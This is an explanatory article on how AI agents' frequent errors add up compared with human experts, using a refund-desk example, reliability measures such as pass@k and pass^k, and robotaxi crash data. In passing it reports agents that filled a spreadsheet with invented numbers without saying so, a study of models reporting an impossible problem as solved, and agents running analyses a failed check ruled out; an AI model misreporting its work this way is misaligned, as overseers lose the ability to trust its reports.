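# Frequent, Error-Prone AI Actions and Rare Expert Ones: How Errors Add Up and How to Oversee Them

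## What changes when the one who acts is fast and fallible?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, changing files, sending messages or moving money, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Software engineers adopted agents first, and businesses are now also trying them in customer service, sales and finance. An agent works faster than a person and can run as many copies at once, so it may take thousands of actions in the time a human expert takes a few dozen. On many kinds of work, it also makes mistakes more often than the expert does. Oversight is how people prevent, find or limit such mistakes. Many familiar forms of oversight, such as having a manager sign off on each decision, are designed for someone who acts slowly. Whether they suit an agent depends partly on how its errors add up.

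### Actions, errors and stakes

An *action* is one step by an agent or person that takes effect in the world, such as issuing a refund or changing a file. The *error rate* is the share of actions that are wrong. *Volume* is the number of actions in a given period, and *stakes* are the loss a single wrong action can cause.

The unit for counting errors matters, because people and AI agents divide the same work into steps of very different sizes. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded human workers and four agent set-ups on the same 16 office tasks. The average human recording held 981 actions and the average agent recording about 34, largely because a typical human action was typing a short phrase, while a single agent action could write an entire file. An error rate per phrase can't be compared with an error rate per file, so a fair comparison needs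 a unit that both sides complete, such as one decided case.

A *reversible action* is one whose effects someone can undo with little effort if they find the error in time. Most agent actions seem to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers' traffic. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer. The estimate covers one provider, and the model classified each call without information about the larger system around it. At that rate, 4,000 actions a day would still include 32 irreversible ones.

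The words "in time" also matter, because even an error that is easy to correct has to be noticed first. Some of the agents that Wang and colleagues studied could not read scanned bills, and filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented numbers without saying so.

### The refund desk

Suppose an online shop handles refund requests, with round numbers invented for illustration. A human expert decides 40 cases a day and gets 1% wrong, while an agent decides 4,000 a day and gets 3% wrong. Each decision is worth $5 to the shop and its customers, and each error costs $20. The table also includes a team of 100 experts, who could match the agent's volume.

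| | Decisions a day | Error rate | Errors a day | Losses from errors | Net value before wages and running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 40 | 1% | 0.4 | $8 | $192 |
| The agent | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | $2,400 | $17,600 |
| 100 experts | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | $800 | $19,200 |

Replacing one expert with the agent multiplies errors by 300: a hundredfold from volume and threefold from the higher error rate. Net value rises about 92-fold. The general formula is

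net value = n(b − ph)

where n is the number of actions, b the value of each action, p the error rate and h the loss from each error. The expert's average decision is worth $5 − 0.01 × $20 = $4.80, and the agent's is worth $5 − 0.03 × $20 = $4.40. The agent does slightly worse on each case and decides a hundred times as many.

Net value reaches zero when p equals b/h, which is 25% at the refund desk. Below that break-even error rate, each further decision adds value on average, but above it, deciding faster increases the loss. At an error rate of 30%, the expert would lose the shop $40 a day and the agent would lose it $4,000. The formula counts the $5 even for a wrong decision, on the assumption that closing a case is worth something, and then subtracts the $20. If a wrong decision earned nothing, the break-even rate would be b/(b + h), or 20%.

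This comparison depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the four-thousandth case is worth as much as the fortieth. If only 40 customers a day ask for refunds, the agent gains nothing from its speed and produces $176 of net value against the expert's $192. The second is that $20 is a fair average cost for an error, which fails if a few errors cost vastly more than the rest.

How errors relate to one another affects their day-to-day pattern but not their expected number, n × p. Errors are *independent* when one wrong action makes another neither more nor less likely. With independent errors, the agent would make between about 98 and 142 mistakes on 95% of days. If the agent instead misreads the returns policy on three days in every hundred, it might get every case wrong on those days and none wrong otherwise. The average would still be 120 mistakes a day, but the shop would go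 weeks without any and then have 4,000 in a single day.

The supervisor's job also changes in kind. If the expert's errors are independent, about two days in three pass without any, and a supervisor can discuss each one as it occurs. The agent makes 120 errors a day, too many to discuss individually, so its supervisor has to manage their overall number, much as a factory manages defects. Small improvements in the error rate then become valuable. Cutting the agent's rate from 3% to 2% would save $800 a day, while cutting the expert's from 1% to zero would save $8. The shop could therefore spend up to $800 a day on checks that achieve the agent's improvement.

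### The same volume, and three rankings

Comparing one expert with the agent mixes two differences, accuracy and volume. The bottom row of the table separates them by holding volume at 4,000 decisions a day. At that volume, 100 experts would make 40 errors and the agent makes 120, so the agent's lower accuracy costs an extra $1,600 a day. The agent is the better choice if the wages of the 100 experts exceed its running costs by more than $1,600 a day, or $16 per expert.

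Real cost differences can easily be that large. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, people charged $24.79 on average, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on the model it used. Neither agent figure includes pay for anyone who checks the work. The shop also might not hire the 100 experts at all, because an expert whose day costs more than $192 loses it money however accurate the decisions are. In that case, the realistic alternative to the agent is a crude rule, such as refunding everyone, or a long queue.

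The same two workers can therefore rank differently on error per action, total harm and net value. The expert has the lower error per action, which is the figure to use when choosing who should decide a particular case, especially one with high stakes. The expert also does less total harm, and would still do less if the agent became much more accurate. To match the expert's 0.4 errors a day at its present volume, the agent would need an error rate of 0.01%, a hundredth of the expert's. The agent produces more net value than the single expert, and probably more than the 100 experts once their pay is subtracted.

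Net value is the natural measure for deciding whether to use the agent, but it combines gains and losses that fall on different people. A customer wrongly refused a refund doesn't benefit from the thousands of correct decisions made that day. Someone can therefore accept the calculation and still think that 120 such customers a day is too many.

### Do agents really do worse per action?

The refund desk example assumes an agent three times as error-prone as the expert. Evidence from freelance projects supports the assumption that agents err more often, though the gap is closing quickly. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Agents received the same brief and files. Three human evaluators then compared each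 result with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as work at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%. Many failures were elementary. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, and about 18% had corrupt or unusable files. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise may reflect better working conditions, since the Center had begun to give each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with professional software, and a second agent to criticize its drafts. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, about double the 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

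The strongest agent thus still falls short on nearly six projects in ten. This is a failure rate per project, not per action, and a single bad action among many can make a project fail. The index also doesn't measure how often hired freelancers deliver unusable work, because it uses professionals' successful work as the standard. Wang and colleagues gave people and agents built on 2025 models the same tests, and found that the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower.

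Driving is the opposite case. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77). Over the whole distance, that comes to roughly 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The comparison excludes freeways.

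Those are the company's own calculations, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, looked only at crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate per mile 68% below that of human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) lists the rate as 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

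This comparison depends a good deal on what counts as an error. Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, while human drivers often don't report minor scrapes. Only 22% of the 736 Waymo crashes in the IIHS data were likely to be serious enough for a police report, so comparing all 736 with police-reported crashes by human drivers would have made the cars look far worse than they are.

The human baseline also differs from the one at the refund desk. Waymo's benchmark includes all drivers, even drunk and exhausted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The record therefore shows an agent outperforming the average driver, which is easier than outperforming an expert.

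Even a much lower error rate does not guarantee less total harm, since cheap rides may lead to more driving. Whether total crashes rise depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace. With a crash rate 82% lower, injury crashes rise if people take more than about 5.6 robotaxi miles for each human-driven mile they give up. If the robotaxi miles replace no human driving, any increase adds crashes. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% before crashes increased, and that this is unrealistic. The arithmetic does not support that threshold, because a total mileage figure does not show how much human driving was replaced.

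### Averages and worst cases

In 2022, driverless cars seemed stuck, while AI systems for text and images were improving fast. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post that year on the forum LessWrong, suggested that this was because benchmarks measure average performance, while driving requires a system to match people's worst-case performance. The post estimated that the United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in ten billion. The best comparable figure in the post for a language model was a failure rate of about three in 100,000, which is several hundred thousand times higher.

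The post called its numbers rough, and commenters found a weakness in them: a driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. Drivers can correct most wrong decisions with the next one, as when the car drifts and they steer back. Other commenters attributed part of the low error rate to engineers, who design roads and vehicles so that mistakes do less harm. The one-in-ten-billion figure therefore measures the errors that remain after people have recovered from nearly all of their mistakes, rather than how often they make them. It depends as much on actions being reversible as on skill.

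The post's main example is out of date, but the distinction it drew still holds. An average can hide an agent that succeeds on a task today and fails on the same task tomorrow. The measure pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, reveals this inconsistency. An average can also hide rare disasters. Waymo does not yet report a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the post's national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.7 deaths over 271 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a 7% chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of a lower rate.

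The refund desk has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Checking one day of the agent's decisions gives a fair estimate of its 3% error rate. But a type of case that turns up once in a million decisions would reach the agent about every 250 days, and the expert about once in a hundred years of work.

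## What do pass@k, pass^k and other reliability measures tell an overseer?

Two different agents can both have an error rate of 3%. One has a small chance of going wrong on any case, while the other always gets the same 97% of cases right and the remaining 3% wrong. If a supervisor can work out which cases the second agent gets wrong, they can send those cases to a person. This doesn't work for the first agent because its errors fall at random. Testers can tell the two agents apart by running each several times on the same tasks.

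### Three measures from repeated attempts

*Pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, which is the ordinary success rate. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability s, and its attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

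pass^k = s^k

A benchmark score is the average of these values over all the tasks. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a model writes several programs for the same problem and unit tests (short automatic checks of what a program does) identify any that work. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit the standard pass@k estimator to Mark Chen and colleagues (2021).

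*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed the more recent measure, pass^k, for customer service, where one good answer out of eight leaves seven customers without one. The benchmark is similar to the refund desk. A language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle and exchange a chair. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the shop's database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the required information. The customer's wishes stay the same across attempts, but the wording of the conversation varies.

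GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Current models score much higher on single attempts, though their scores still fall when every attempt has to succeed.

### Three agents with the same average

Suppose three agents each succeed on 80% of attempts. The *scattered* agent has an 80% chance on every task. The *split* agent always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth. The *mixed* agent always solves half of the tasks and has a 60% chance on each of the others.

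| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 80% | 99.9997% | 17% |
| Mixed | 80% | 99.97% | 51% |
| Split | 80% | 80% | 80% |

For a given average, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard for the agent. To see why, write E for an average over tasks and μ for the average success probability, E[s]. For k greater than 1, the curve s^k bends upward, so it never goes below the straight line that touches it at μ:

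s^k ≥ μ^k + kμ^(k−1)(s − μ)

Now average both sides over the tasks. The average of s − μ is zero, so the last term vanishes and leaves

E[s^k] ≥ μ^k

When k is 2, the difference between the two sides equals the variance of s across tasks. Since s^k can't exceed s, pass^k can't exceed the average success rate. An agent that averages 80% therefore has a pass^8 between 17% and 80%, and a higher value indicates that its failures are more concentrated on particular tasks. The same argument applied to failures puts pass@8 between 80% and almost 100%, with the highest value when failures are spread evenly across tasks.

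If every retail task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, its 61% success rate would give a pass^8 of about 2%. The measured pass^8 was 25%, far above that, so the model must have solved a good number of tasks almost every time. But 25% is also far below 61%, so on many other tasks success was partly luck.

Pass^k adds to the average success rate by showing how an agent's errors are distributed across tasks. It is easy to misread as a forecast of a day's work. If eight customers bring eight different requests, chosen at random, each of the three agents has a 17% chance of deciding all eight correctly, and all three have the same expected number of errors. The agents differ only when the same task recurs, as when eight customers make the same request or a company runs the same report every night.

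That information affects what a supervisor can do. At the refund desk, an agent with scattered errors would have a pass^8 of 78% and one with split errors would have 97%, though both would make 120 errors a day. If the errors are split, the shop might find that they all involve, for example, items bought with gift cards, and could rewrite the policy or give those cases to a person. If they are scattered, there is no such category, but a second attempt at a case will usually succeed, so voting and retries can help.

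### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody can observe s directly. Testers run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The formula for pass^k gives the share of all possible groups of k runs, drawn from the n on record, in which every run succeeded. Testers calculate it for each task and then average the results. It requires at least k runs of each task, so estimating the chance of 4,000 successes in a row with it would take at least 4,000 runs per task.

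Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of one task. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one of them consists entirely of successes, so the formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%. A simpler "plug-in" method raises the observed success rate to the eighth power, which gives 17%, nearly eight times as high.

If the agent's true success probability is 80%, its pass^8 is 17%, so the plug-in answer from eight successes in ten runs is right. But ten runs won't always produce eight successes. The table lists the main possibilities.

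| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | First formula | Plug-in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |
| Average over many tests | | 17% | 29% |

The first formula is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many tests equals the true value. The plug-in method gives too high a value on average, for the same reason that mixed tasks raise pass^k. The observed success rate varies by chance from test to test, and because the curve bends upward, lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it.

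The formula is unbiased, but its estimates for this one task have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Averaging over 100 such tasks would reduce that to about 3 points, so a benchmark-wide pass^8 can be informative even when the figures for individual tasks are nearly worthless. A perfect record can also be misleading. Ten successes in ten runs give a pass^10 of 100% by either method, but an agent with a true success rate of 74% has about a 5% chance of achieving that, which is its true pass^10.

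Extra runs also can't replace extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeded on 48% of attempts. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct standard error for performance on new tasks is 7.3 points, because the test includes only 20 tasks. A supervisor should therefore add tasks to learn how an agent will cope with unfamiliar work, and add runs to learn whether it is consistent on familiar work.

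Published scores often rest on a single run of each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents to repair real software. They ran each set-up ten times, and its best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, because small differences in how computers carry out the calculation can still change the result. A new version of an agent that beats the old one by two points after one run of each may therefore be no better.

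*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a study of how to model agent reliability, notes that all of these formulas assume independent attempts and a constant success probability. These assumptions fail if the refund agent misreads the returns policy on three days in every hundred. A tester who runs a case ten times on a normal day will see ten successes and estimate pass^10 at 100%. Spreading the ten runs over ten months would be more informative.

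### Matching the measure to the oversight

Pass@k suits tasks where a reliable check can pick out a good attempt and failed attempts do little harm. For example, a programmer can ask an agent for eight versions of a function, run the tests, keep one that passes and delete the rest. The overseer should then put most of their effort into the check.

Checks are often weaker than they look. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 70 refactoring tasks, which ask an agent to reorganize code without changing what it does. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks if judged by software tests alone. Pass rates were roughly 15 to 40 percentage points lower on a separate checklist, which included whether the agent had finished the restructuring and removed the old code. A programmer who relied only on tests to choose among eight attempts could easily keep an unfinished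 one.

Pass^k suits recurring tasks in which every attempt takes effect. For example, an agent that handles refunds makes each decision for a different customer, so no one can pick the best of eight attempts. Such an agent could have a pass@8 of nearly 100% and still make the wrong decision for one customer in five.

But pass^k counts one failure in eight tries as heavily as eight failures. That is reasonable when a single failure spoils the whole, as in a payroll run that has to be right every month. When errors are small, separate and reversible, the average success rate matters more. The refund desk's net value would be the same whether the agent's errors were scattered or split. The shop would use pass@1 to decide whether the agent is worth using and pass^k to decide how to reduce its errors.

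How much inconsistency is tolerable also depends on who acts on the result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that work alone. A programmer who reviews an assistant's code before using it catches some of the failures, but an unattended agent's work gets no such review. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working alone.

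### How consistent are current agents?

Computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through mouse and keyboard, now beat the human baseline on some tests when given a single attempt. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran such agents repeatedly on a standard set of desktop tasks in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten.

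The table compares results from several studies. The last column gives the pass^k each agent would have if all the tasks were equally hard for it.

| Agent and work | k | pass@1 | pass^k | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail service | 8 | 61% | 25% | 2% | Yao and colleagues |
| DeepSWE-preview, software repair | 5 | 34% | 16% | 0.5% | Bjarnason and colleagues |
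| Devstral-2, software repair | 5 | 64% | 49% | 10% | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7, varied software work | 3 | 42% | 29% | 7% | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, desktop tasks | 3 | 70% | 61% | 35% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |

In every row, the measured pass^k is well above the last column and well below pass@1. These agents consistently solve some tasks, consistently fail others, and succeed at the rest only some of the time. A single score doesn't show how large that last group is. On the SWE Atlas tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 35% and 32%, a gap of three points. When all three runs had to succeed, they scored 23% and 14%, a gap of nine points.

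Repeated runs also separated two newer models whose first-run scores were too close to tell apart. In a test described in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 solvable engineering problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

Some of the inconsistency comes from ambiguous instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their desktop tasks to state what would count as success, pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By contrast, removing the randomness from three smaller models' word choices made two of them more reliable and the third less so. The rewriting relied on the benchmark's scoring scripts, which define success more precisely than most real workplaces do. Still, a supervisor who finds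 an agent erratic on some kind of case can check whether the written policy for those cases can be read in two ways.

Training can also make an agent more consistent without greatly extending what it can do. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on simulated business tasks. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, but it solved more of them on the first try. In the banking-support scenario, the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%. The measured rate rose on 69 of the 104 tasks there and fell on 28. Some of those falls will be due to chance, but a supervisor who has learned which cases an agent handles badly can't assume they will be the same after an update.

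### Easy questions, asked four times

Even very capable models are not fully consistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts are grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They got at least one prompt right in every family, and all four right in 86% of families on average. Among the lowest-ranked models, the gap between these two rates reached 80 percentage points.

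For the best models, the fall to 86% is roughly what independent errors would produce. Four independent answers would all be right 85% of the time at a success rate of 96%, and 92% of the time at 98%. The remaining errors therefore seem to be spread thinly across many families rather than concentrated in a few that a supervisor could set aside. However, visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, so sending image questions to a person might remove many of the errors.

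These figures don't carry over directly to ordinary work. The Google team that built the exam was looking for weak spots, so it chose prompts that were easy to explain and simple to solve, where a leading model's failure would be surprising, rather than sampling what users ask.

### Beyond success and failure

Pass@k and pass^k both score each attempt only as a success or a failure. An overseer may also want to know whether the agent breaks rules along the way, or whether it can recognize cases where it may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics for them.

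| Dimension | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Whether repeated runs of a task agree |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompt | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
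| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats, and asked agents after each task how confident they were.

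Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nil on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures and format changes well, but some did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. The computing they used for a task also varied widely, which makes costs hard to budget.

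Outcome consistency remained low across the models. The formula is

C_out = average over tasks of (2ŝ − 1)²

where ŝ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the runs divide four to one, and 0.04 if they divide three to two. The split agent would score 1 and the scattered agent 0.36. With only five runs the formula is somewhat flattering, because chance produces some unanimous results, and the scattered agent would score 0.49 on average.

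Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The formula for outcome consistency could also explain the result. A weak model that fails a hard task every time scores 1, while a better model that solves it half the time scores close to zero. Outcome consistency can therefore fall as an agent improves. This is a reason to read it alongside pass^k, which is zero for a task that the agent fails every time.

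### Can the agent flag its own errors?

Confidence scores can help determine which cases an agent should escalate to a person. *Calibration* measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate, for example, whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. To calculate it, Rabanser and colleagues paired each success with each failure and counted how often the success had the higher confidence, which would be 50% of the time if the scores were random.

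An agent's confidence reports can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which cases to escalate. Suppose the refund agent reports 97% confidence on every case and is right 97% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its reports give no clue to which 120 of the day's 4,000 decisions are wrong. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right decisions from wrong ones, would also look excellent. Calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, it would be 0.97 out of 1.

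In the tests, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. A company that plans to rely on its agent to flag doubtful cases should measure discrimination on its own cases, because an agent can be well calibrated, or do well on someone else's benchmark, and still discriminate poorly on the company's cases.

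### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because it concerns rare events, and an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Recent models broke the rules less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund.

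Their safety score still involves some averaging. It equals 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a severe one counts 1. An agent that commits minor violations on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits severe ones on 1%. A severe violation therefore counts only four times as much as a minor one, although at the refund desk, publishing the customer database could cost many thousands of times as much as one wrong refund. An overseer would do better to count severe violations separately and base the weights on actual losses.

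Rabanser and colleagues list further limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each model ran with only one set of supporting software per benchmark, though another set might have made it more or less reliable. A language model judged the safety violations and could be wrong. The choice of metrics and weights is partly subjective. Running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The broad finding that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy depends partly on these choices. The low outcome consistency is harder to attribute to them, since it was measured by running the same task five times.

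### Consistently wrong

A consistent agent may be making the same mistake every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), Peng, Cheng and colleagues tested this with 97 tasks modeled on industrial quality control. An analyst who wants to know whether a manufacturing process can meet its specifications must first check that the process is stable. If it isn't, the next calculation is meaningless, and the analyst should stop or switch to another method. The benchmark puts an agent at the same point in a job with two sets of data, one that permits the next step and one that rules it out.

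Across 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, agents made the right decision 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should not have. Failure to detect the problem does not fully explain the difference, because in 174 of the wrong decisions, the agent correctly computed the failed check and then ran the analysis that the check ruled out.

Repeating the tasks did little to expose these errors. Depending on the model, agents completed 23% to 37% of all tasks at least once in three attempts, and 10% to 29% in all three. Even the best agent failed more than 60% of the tasks on every attempt. Eighteen tasks called for a switch of method, and 11 of the 13 agents completed none of them three times out of three. In 216 of the 234 first attempts at those tasks, the agent went ahead with a calculation it should have abandoned. Anyone who compared the runs, or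 even models from different companies, would have seen near-unanimous agreement on the wrong step. This is a *shared error*, one that many actions, copies or models make together because it has one cause.

The scoring is strict, since running a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Human experts read a sample of the reports and found that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or switched. That is still high, though much lower than a failure rate of about 80%.

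Changing the instructions helped some agents. When Peng and colleagues told agents that a justified stop would count as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's success at stopping or switching rose from 23% to 79%, but its success at continuing when appropriate fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models all stayed below 50% on decisions to stop or switch.

An average over ordinary work can hide this kind of failure almost completely, because most cases call for the usual action. Suppose that 97% of the refund desk's customers deserve their refunds and the agent approves everyone. It would have an error rate of 3%, a perfect outcome consistency of 1, and a pass^8 of 97%, the highest possible for that error rate. Yet it would never have applied the returns policy. To catch such an agent, the shop would have to test it on requests it should refuse and report those results separately.

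## When do many errors cancel out?

When people say that an agent's many small errors "wash out", they may mean that opposite errors offset each other, that the daily total becomes predictable, or that several attempts at one decision combine into a better one. A predictable total does not reduce the loss. Offsetting errors and combining attempts can reduce it, but neither reduces an error that all the actions or attempts share.

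### Errors in opposite directions

Suppose the refund agent's 120 daily errors are all wrong amounts, each equally likely to be $20 too high or $20 too low. The shop's net cash error averages zero, and on 95% of days it is less than about $430 in either direction, even though the individual errors add up to $2,400. The errors offset each other because some are too high and others too low, and all of them pass through one account.

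The errors don't cancel out for the customers. About 60 of them receive too little, and overpaying the other 60 doesn't help them. If every error counts as a $20 loss, as in the original example, no error can offset another. Losses come to $2,400 on 4,000 decisions and $24,000 on 40,000, or 60 cents per decision at any volume.

For errors to cancel, overestimates and underestimates must also balance. Suppose the agent's estimates of partial refunds for damaged goods are $1 too high on average, with a random spread of $10 around that average. In a single case, the bias is hard to notice among the random errors. Over n cases, the bias adds up to n dollars, while the random errors typically leave a net of about 10√n dollars. Both equal $100 at 100 cases. Over 4,000 cases, the bias costs the shop $4,000, while the random errors typically move the total by about $630. Small biases therefore matter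 more, relative to random errors, as the number of cases grows.

### A more predictable total

Let r be the correlation between the errors in two decisions made on the same day. It is zero if the errors are independent and one if the two decisions are always right or wrong together. The number of errors in n decisions then has

variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The first part, np(1 − p), is the variance for independent errors. The bracket accounts for pairs of decisions. Each decision pairs with n − 1 others, so even a tiny r has a large effect when n is large.

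If errors at the refund desk are independent, the standard deviation is about 11 errors a day. With r = 0.01, the bracket equals 41 and the standard deviation rises to about 69. A correlation this small is hard to notice in individual cases, because if one decision is wrong, the chance that another decision that day is wrong is about 4% instead of 3%. This correlation could arise if the error rate were 1.3% on half of all days and 4.7% on the other half, perhaps because some days bring more unfamiliar products. The agent would then make about 52 errors on a good day and 188 on a bad one.

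| Decisions a day | Average errors | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 3.4 (28% of average) | 7.6 (64%) |
| 4,000 | 120 | 11 (9%) | 69 (58%) |
| 40,000 | 1,200 | 34 (3%) | 683 (57%) |

When errors are independent, their total becomes more predictable relative to its size as the number of actions grows. But if errors are correlated, the relative spread levels off at √(r(1 − p)/p), which is 57% here.

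The average loss is the same either way, but predictability lets the shop budget for errors and recognize a bad day. A day with 160 errors strongly suggests that something has changed if errors are independent, but is unremarkable if r is 0.01.

### Averaging several attempts

An agent can also make the same estimate several times and average the results. Suppose that each attempt misses the true value by a fixed bias b plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The average of k independent attempts then has

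mean squared error = b² + σ²/k

Extra attempts shrink the second term and leave the first as it was. If every attempt has the same bias, so does the average.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 openly available models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If each model's answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. About 90% of the variance in error came from an error shared by all of a model's answers to the same question.

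Debate didn't help much either. After three rounds, the answers within a team were much closer together, but the error they shared was almost unchanged. The models were small by current standards, and stronger ones may have smaller biases. Still, agreement among repeated answers showed only that the random part of the error was small.

The same problem can affect more elaborate work. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a finance project that 164 human research teams had already completed. The task was to estimate six yearly trends from 720 million trades in stock index futures. The model wrote its own analysis code, and the three researchers collected 158 sets of results from it.

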